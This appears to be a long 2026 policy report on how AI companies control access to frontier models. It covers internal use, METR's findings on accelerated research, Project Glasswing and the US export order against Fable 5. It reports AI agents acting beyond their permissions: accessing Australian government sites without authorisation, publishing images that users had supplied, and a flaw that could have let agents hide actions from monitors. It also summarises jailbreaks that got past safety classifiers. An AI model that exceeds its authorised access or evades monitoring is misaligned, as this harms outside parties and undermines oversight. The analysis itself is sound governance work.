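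Keeping the models inside the company did not protect other outsiders either. La Opinión reports 53 cases in which agents in OpenAI's research environment published images that users had supplied. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

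#### The company's own research

An internal model can also help build its successor. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal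 polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. It also cannot mean that research as a whole was going 12 times faster, since the measured rate of progress had only about doubled.

These results change how much time a company gains by keeping a model internal. Suppose it withholds a model for a year so that its safety researchers can catch up, while its other researchers use the model to develop the next one. At the rate METR found, those researchers would make about as much progress in that year as they would have made in two years at the earlier pace. The public would be safe from misuse of the first model, but the company would hold a much more powerful one, and its safety researchers might be further behind than when they started. To gain time from secrecy, the company also has to limit its own use of the model.

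#### What insiders know and others don't

Outsiders have to judge AI progress mainly from public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone with only that evidence could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. That argument no longer works once Anthropic's internal models are included.

Even careful public statements can give readers a different impression from the one insiders have. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.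 METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds that depend on the speed of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report.

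Those affected by harm can also be slow to learn of it. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June, but Australia learned of it in September, from an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the matter.

### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he meant AI at least as good as the best human experts at every kind of intellectual work. He expected a leading company to use such a system for its own research first, while the public knew little about it.

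Kokotajlo's safety argument is that if the company kept the system secret, only the experts inside the project could check whether it was under control. Those few experts would be working fast, alongside colleagues who wanted to go ahead. If the company published its evidence, many more scientists could look for mistakes. Kokotajlo also objected that a handful of leaders would be taking a risk on everyone's behalf. If the system worked, those leaders would gain great power over people who had never had a say. A later section covers how insiders might use such a system to seize control of a country.

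*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argues that much of AI governance concentrates on the release of products to outside users, so a model could do important work inside a company for months with little external scrutiny. It could speed up research, and the company could use the better models that resulted to speed up research again. Governments might learn of this only when the company was already far ahead. Stix and colleagues note that safety rules in other industries apply before anything is sold, and that a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens, for example, needs precautions even if no pathogen ever leaves the building.

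They want companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, decide which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what purposes, and set up a body to oversee those decisions. Companies would also share selected information with governments and plan for emergencies with them. Most of this would not require a company to publish anything that helps a competitor.

The events of 2026 support the argument about checking, with a qualification. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that its own staff had missed. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Clem Delangue, Hugging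 Face's chief executive, concluded that no company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. He has a commercial interest in that view, because his company depends on open models. METR and Redwood also worked by agreement with OpenAI, under controlled access to its systems, which shows that outsiders can check a secret project without making it public if the company lets them in.

Outsiders have less influence over the decisions themselves. OpenAI decided when its safety work was good enough to resume training, and the public learned on October 23 that training had resumed on October 1. The company has a safety committee, but people who might be harmed by a mistake had no part in the decision. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

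### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have two serious arguments against disclosure. First, rivals who learn that a secret model exists also learn what is possible, just as they would from news of a deletion, and details of how the company built it may help them build a similar one sooner. If those rivals are less careful, openness could make everyone less safe. Second, disclosure can help thieves, because they can learn what is worth stealing from a description of a model's abilities, and may learn how to steal it from a description of its defences.

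Kokotajlo used to think that news of milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he had changed his mind, because he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out, just as Soviet spies learned of the American atomic bomb project while the American public did not. If he is right, secrecy mostly keeps information from the people who might object. But his argument applies better to news of a breakthrough than to methods, because a rival that is already trying its hardest can still benefit from learning which experiments worked.

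The companies disclose some facts about their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Anyone who saw these results knew that the models existed and roughly how capable they were. A company that advertises such abilities cannot easily argue that publishing test results at a similar level of detail would be dangerous. It has a much stronger case for keeping training methods, security arrangements and unrepaired flaws secret.

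#### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic gave METR sensitive data, including scores for unreleased models, and left it free to reach its own conclusions. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

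Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

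METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but, as thezvi notes, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Other researchers therefore cannot examine METR's reasoning on one of the questions that matter most for policy. This matters more because the evidence was unclear. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

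McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, because a list of the techniques that had doubled a company's rate of progress would be very useful to its competitors. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the same passages, weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. METR was at least allowed to say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and to describe in general terms the important evidence METR had to leave out. Otherwise, readers might have taken the published evidence for the whole case.

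A better agreement could let METR state which redactions it considered necessary for safety, or give a government agency the full version. Anthropic could also promise to publish the missing passages after a fixed period. Competitors will probably discover many of the same techniques within a year or so. Secrecy would then do little to slow them, but researchers could still use the evidence to check whether METR had been right. McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing the arguments on both sides.

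## Letting chosen users in: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

If a company keeps a dangerous model to itself, nobody else can use it to prepare for a less careful developer building something similar. Controlled access avoids this problem. In the clearest example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, said it did not plan to release the model to the public, and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

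Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use, and at writing exploits, the programs that use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

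Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon and feared that some would release their models without protection against misuse. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, with up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some outside developers found the restriction reasonable, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

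### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others received the model. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, which brought the total to roughly 200. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need tools this good.

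Early access was uneven, for example among banks. JPMorganChase had the model from the start. Within days of the announcement, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank executives to warn them about the model, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon began testing it. European banks did not get access. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic in April for limiting access, and by May the French company Mistral AI was developing a model for European banks.

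A member of a Chinese think tank asked for access at a conference in Singapore in April, and Anthropic refused. American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly directed the request, but the Chinese embassy in Washington denied it. The refusal fits the programme, which Anthropic designed partly to protect the United States and its allies from state hackers. Chinese users still benefit when somebody repairs Linux or FFmpeg, because anyone can install the update, but they get no such help with software that only Chinese companies make.

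### The uninvited users

Several people outside the programme gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly belonged to a private Discord channel and used details from a recent data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. The public learned of this two weeks later. In an earlier lapse, in March, Anthropic left drafts of a blog post about the model in a database that anyone could read.

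Nothing suggests that the intruders got the weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But the incident shows that controlled access is much more vulnerable than internal-only use, because every partner has employees, contractors and passwords, and an attacker needs only one of them. Quadrupling the number of partners in June made this risk harder to manage. Anthropic required the new organisations to meet its security standards before they got access to the model. For the next models, it also began keeping records of all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests.

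### One model, two products

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew no other developer had either. Seven days later, it released a model of this class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

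On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. The difference is in the classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier detects one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

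Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones. The company could therefore approve a user for one dangerous subject without giving them access to the others. With Mythos Preview, it could only grant or refuse access to the whole model. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

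A defender and an attacker often ask the same question, so the classifiers cannot separate them reliably. Anthropic therefore blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the extra blocking as a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past a classifier will usually reach only the harmless tasks inside the margin. The extra blocking hinders defenders who lack approval. Hugging Face had this trouble with American models when it tried to investigate its break-in.

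Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants did not find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test before the launch. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but the gap is large.

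An American government order interrupted access to both versions on June 12, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. The two-version approach then became routine. According to SC Media, OpenAI reserved the strongest defensive abilities of GPT-5.6 for approved users of its own programme. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Professionals can apply for the level that suits their work.

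### What the head start bought

The partners found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

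Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired in total, but there are signs that they repaired a lot. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Epoch AI counted public records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found that they were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Companies usually publish such records once they have a fix, so the increase probably reflects repairs as well as discoveries.

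Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself, using Claude to find suspected flaws. Six outside security firms tried to reproduce some of these flaws, judged how serious they were and wrote reports. By May 22, Anthropic had sent another 1,129 suspected flaws directly to maintainers who had asked for them unchecked. The maintainers had to confirm each flaw and write a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious one. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

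*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first public totals. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and calculated that about a tenth had reached a maintainer and fewer than one in a hundred had a fix (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The latest totals, which include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos, are somewhat better (Anthropic, 2026).

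| Count | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, Anthropic | 23,019 | 1,596 (6.9%) | 97 (0.4%) |
| September, Garrity | 26,153 | 9.8% | 202 (0.8%) |
| November 2, Anthropic | 37,966 | 5,087 (13.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |

Garrity's percentage makes the repair work look worse than it was, because he divided by all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has reviewed it, so some are mistakes or duplicates. He also used the 202 fixes in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 at the time, and he could not reconcile the two. Of the flaws maintainers had been told about, 6% had a fix by May and 12% by November, which is still low. In May, Anthropic expected many more fixes after the customary 90 days for maintainers to respond.

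Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking skills. Counting from April 7, defenders had until some time between October 7 and November 7 to repair flaws before those models caught up. Anthropic's November 2 count falls near the end of that period, so the whole head start produced about 629 fixes in the open-source code that Anthropic scanned. Another 4,458 flaws had been reported to maintainers but were still without a known fix.

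The backlog is also growing. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149 new ones. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The pace of fixes also slowed slightly, from about 24 a week until late August to about 21 a week after that.

These sums are rough. Some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check are probably wrong. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce, though the count includes fixes that many users have not yet installed. Attackers can work backwards from a fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so users who are slow to update may be less safe for a while after a fix is released than before.

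The head start may also have been shorter than seven months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. On September 29, less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had arrived. That seems only partly true, judging by Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of work with known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum on CyberGym, so the test can no longer separate the best models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

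Large companies with their own security teams made good use of the time, while volunteer maintainers mostly received a long list of work. Anthropic may have contributed to this by committing up to 25 times as much in free use of the model as it gave to open-source groups in cash. Partners can use the model to write fixes as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to review each fix and take responsibility for it. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, with reports that go to maintainers without human review. This removes one delay but leaves even more checking to the maintainers who choose to take part.

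### Doubts about the model

Some security researchers questioned whether Mythos Preview was as unusual as Anthropic suggested. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic replies that publishing flaws before maintainers had fixed them would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. Once the report is published, anyone can repeat the computation to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text. This is a good check against invented discoveries, but until then it cannot show whether a flaw is serious. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical, whereas the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. He also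 complained that Anthropic's totals did not match. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates, so he had good reason to doubt its counts.

Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools he already had. Curl is a hard test, though, because experts and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. The startup AISLE reported that all eight open models it tried, including a small one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of text), could recognise one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a whole program for unknown ones, but the result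 suggests that part of the skill was already available cheaply.

Another critic looked at Anthropic's tests of Mythos on Firefox code, which were run without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos achieved full control in 72.4% of attempts, but in fewer than 5% once the testers removed the two easiest bugs.

Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. It put the model seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought Mythos no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for an early version, but Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. AISI counted both models among the largest jumps it had seen. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending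 on the search. Its clearest advantage there was that it raised fewer false alarms, which matters when human checking is the slowest step.

If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had a sound reason to keep the model from attackers, who need working exploits. Organisations without access lost less than they might have feared, because they could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale. Anthropic made that point in May and urged them to start doing so.

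### Who is protected first

Anthropic chose the first 50 organisations using its own judgement. Most of the choices are easy to defend, because so many people depend on software from Microsoft, Apple or the Linux Foundation. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are major investors in the company. There is no evidence that these ties influenced the selection, and any sensible list would have included the three companies. Still, outsiders had no way to check how Anthropic ranked the organisations it accepted against those it turned down.

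The criterion Anthropic gave in June, that an attack could be catastrophic, raises the harder problem of how to compare a national disaster with a global one. Anthropic did not make 100 million people a condition of entry, but most of the organisations it chose were on that scale. An organisation can reach that scale only in a very large country or through software that many countries share. If Anthropic gives priority to scale, the electricity company of a country with six million people will probably have to wait, even if an attack on it would be a national disaster. Repairs to shared software also protect such a company, but not the specialised systems it runs itself.

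European bank supervisors had no formal say in whether their banks got the model, and neither did the governments of countries outside the first group. The American government gained a say in June. Anthropic needed its approval to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on June 26, and then coordinated with it on access for the other partners, including those abroad. A foreign utility's access therefore depended on two American institutions instead of one, neither of them accountable to the utility's customers.

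Z.ai used this concentration of control as an argument for GLM-5.3. It said open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, without a few closed companies deciding who gets them. Publishing the weights removes that control over access, but it also gives attackers the same model.

In April, Anthropic had suggested a less drastic remedy: an independent body with members from companies and governments, which it said might be best placed to run this kind of work in the long term. Six months later, Anthropic was still running the access programme itself. Its free scanning service for open-source projects uses eligibility rules from an older public programme, so maintainers can see in advance whether they qualify, but banks and utilities have no comparable rules to consult. A new body would struggle to choose hundreds of organisations within a six-month head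 start, so regulators would need to agree on the criteria, and preferably on a first list, before the next such model exists.

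## The state decides who may use it: the American order of June 2026

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic itself chose who could use its most dangerous model. On June 12, 2026, the US government took over that choice by requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic kept the weights, but for eighteen days it could not decide who used the models.

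### Eighteen days

Soon after Anthropic released the two models on June 9, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the finding. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

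David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. Business Standard carried Bloomberg's account of it. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. By midnight Anthropic had turned both models off worldwide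 but kept its older models running.

Anthropic's staff spoke to officials online over the following days, and its engineers met them at the Commerce Department on June 15. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23, the legal software company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

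On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations, mainly large American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

The Indian Express (2026) quotes the conditions from the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, so no court ruled on the order.

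### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require licences for civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department usually does so with public rules and lists, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never sent one this broad.

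The order applied to people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in the same building, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so Anthropic's foreign staff lost access.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country a visitor is in, but it does not show the visitor's nationality. Many people also used Fable through other companies' products, some of which sent it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig points out that a foreign employee or contractor of an American customer could be using the model indirectly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so its only safe option was to turn everything off.

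It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and that someone who types a question and reads an answer never sees the weights or the code. The department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply would probably be that a foreign company could use the answers for distillation. But under the rules, sharing the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the original code, and distillation is similar.

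Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order: a single answer, such as a working attack program, might itself be controlled technology. That could justify a ban on certain answers, but to justify a ban on all use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. The regulation that Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in a specific group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas his order required the same kind of licence to serve civilians in countries such as Denmark.

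### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government never published its reasons. Sacks gave the fullest version of its case. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Jassy had contacted the White House.

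There is a reasonable national-security argument for acting quickly. Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If Fable's safeguards failed, any foreign intelligence service with an account would have had the hacking abilities of Mythos. An official who heard from Amazon that they had failed could hardly wait weeks for proof.

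The finding seems to have been minor. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Amazon's researchers got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

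Anthropic had a lot to gain from this conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the government has published nothing to contradict it, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found that the abilities described in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It argued that because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, the same standard would keep nearly all new models off the market.

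One small bypass can still be a sign of larger ones, so officials had grounds to ask for a short pause while somebody checked. It is harder to see why they included Mythos 5. Its users already had the hacking safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. They lost a tool for repairing important software, the approved American organisations for two weeks and others for longer. Officials may have been separately worried about Glasswing's foreign partners, but they never said so.

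### Speed, expertise, due process and reversibility

The government acted three days after the models came out, far sooner than a court or a legislature could have. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, that speed would have mattered, but it also left nobody time to establish whether he was right. Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it, although the only technical change Anthropic reported was the new classifier.

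The government had the experts it needed, but it is unclear how much they influenced the decision. American officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Kessler said that technical assessment was the job of CAISI, the government's testing centre, which belongs to another part of the Commerce Department. Other departments review licence applications, but he said the law did not require them to review the order, so they had not. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI would have said the same of the old safeguards on June 12, Lutnick either did not ask or was not persuaded. For the first two weeks, the order kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, and Rozenshtein warned that they might be among the people best able to fix it.

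The order's worst failing was its lack of due process. Anthropic had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. In June it got a letter with no explanation and no published standard to meet. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, but its customers had no warning.

The lack of stated reasons also made the government's motives hard to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, and officials soon restricted OpenAI as well, though by request and before the launch. A published explanation would have let outsiders compare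 the two cases. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, warned in CyberScoop of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

The order was easy to reverse because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This model had one because it ran on Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic closed it within hours. The objection does apply to software that people can copy, and the same letter would have been useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Such an order therefore works best against developers who have kept control of their models, who are often the more cautious ones.

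Some effects lasted beyond June 30. Customers had learned that a model they had built into their business could become unavailable in an evening, and that access from abroad depended on a decision in Washington. Anthropic's promises about future models remained in place. The order also set a precedent. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

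### Voluntary review

Kessler was referring to an officially voluntary review process that the government had been building since the spring. On May 5, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI examine new models before release. Anthropic already had such an arrangement. On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

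The executive order directed agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends government networks, would use the test to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and would work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). Another draft would have made the review mandatory.

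The executive order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed one on Anthropic. This did not breach the order, which left the department's existing powers unchanged. It showed what might happen to a company if the government disliked its release.

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials were concerned about the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. On June 24 Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that every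 relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected a staggered launch, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, however, quotes Altman as telling staff in a memo that officials would approve access one customer at a time.

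OpenAI judged that the strongest version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a full working attack by itself. OpenAI argued that the restrictions kept a useful tool from defenders. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that, after talks that led to many changes, the company received what it called a green light and released the model to the public on July 9. The restrictions had lasted 13 days.

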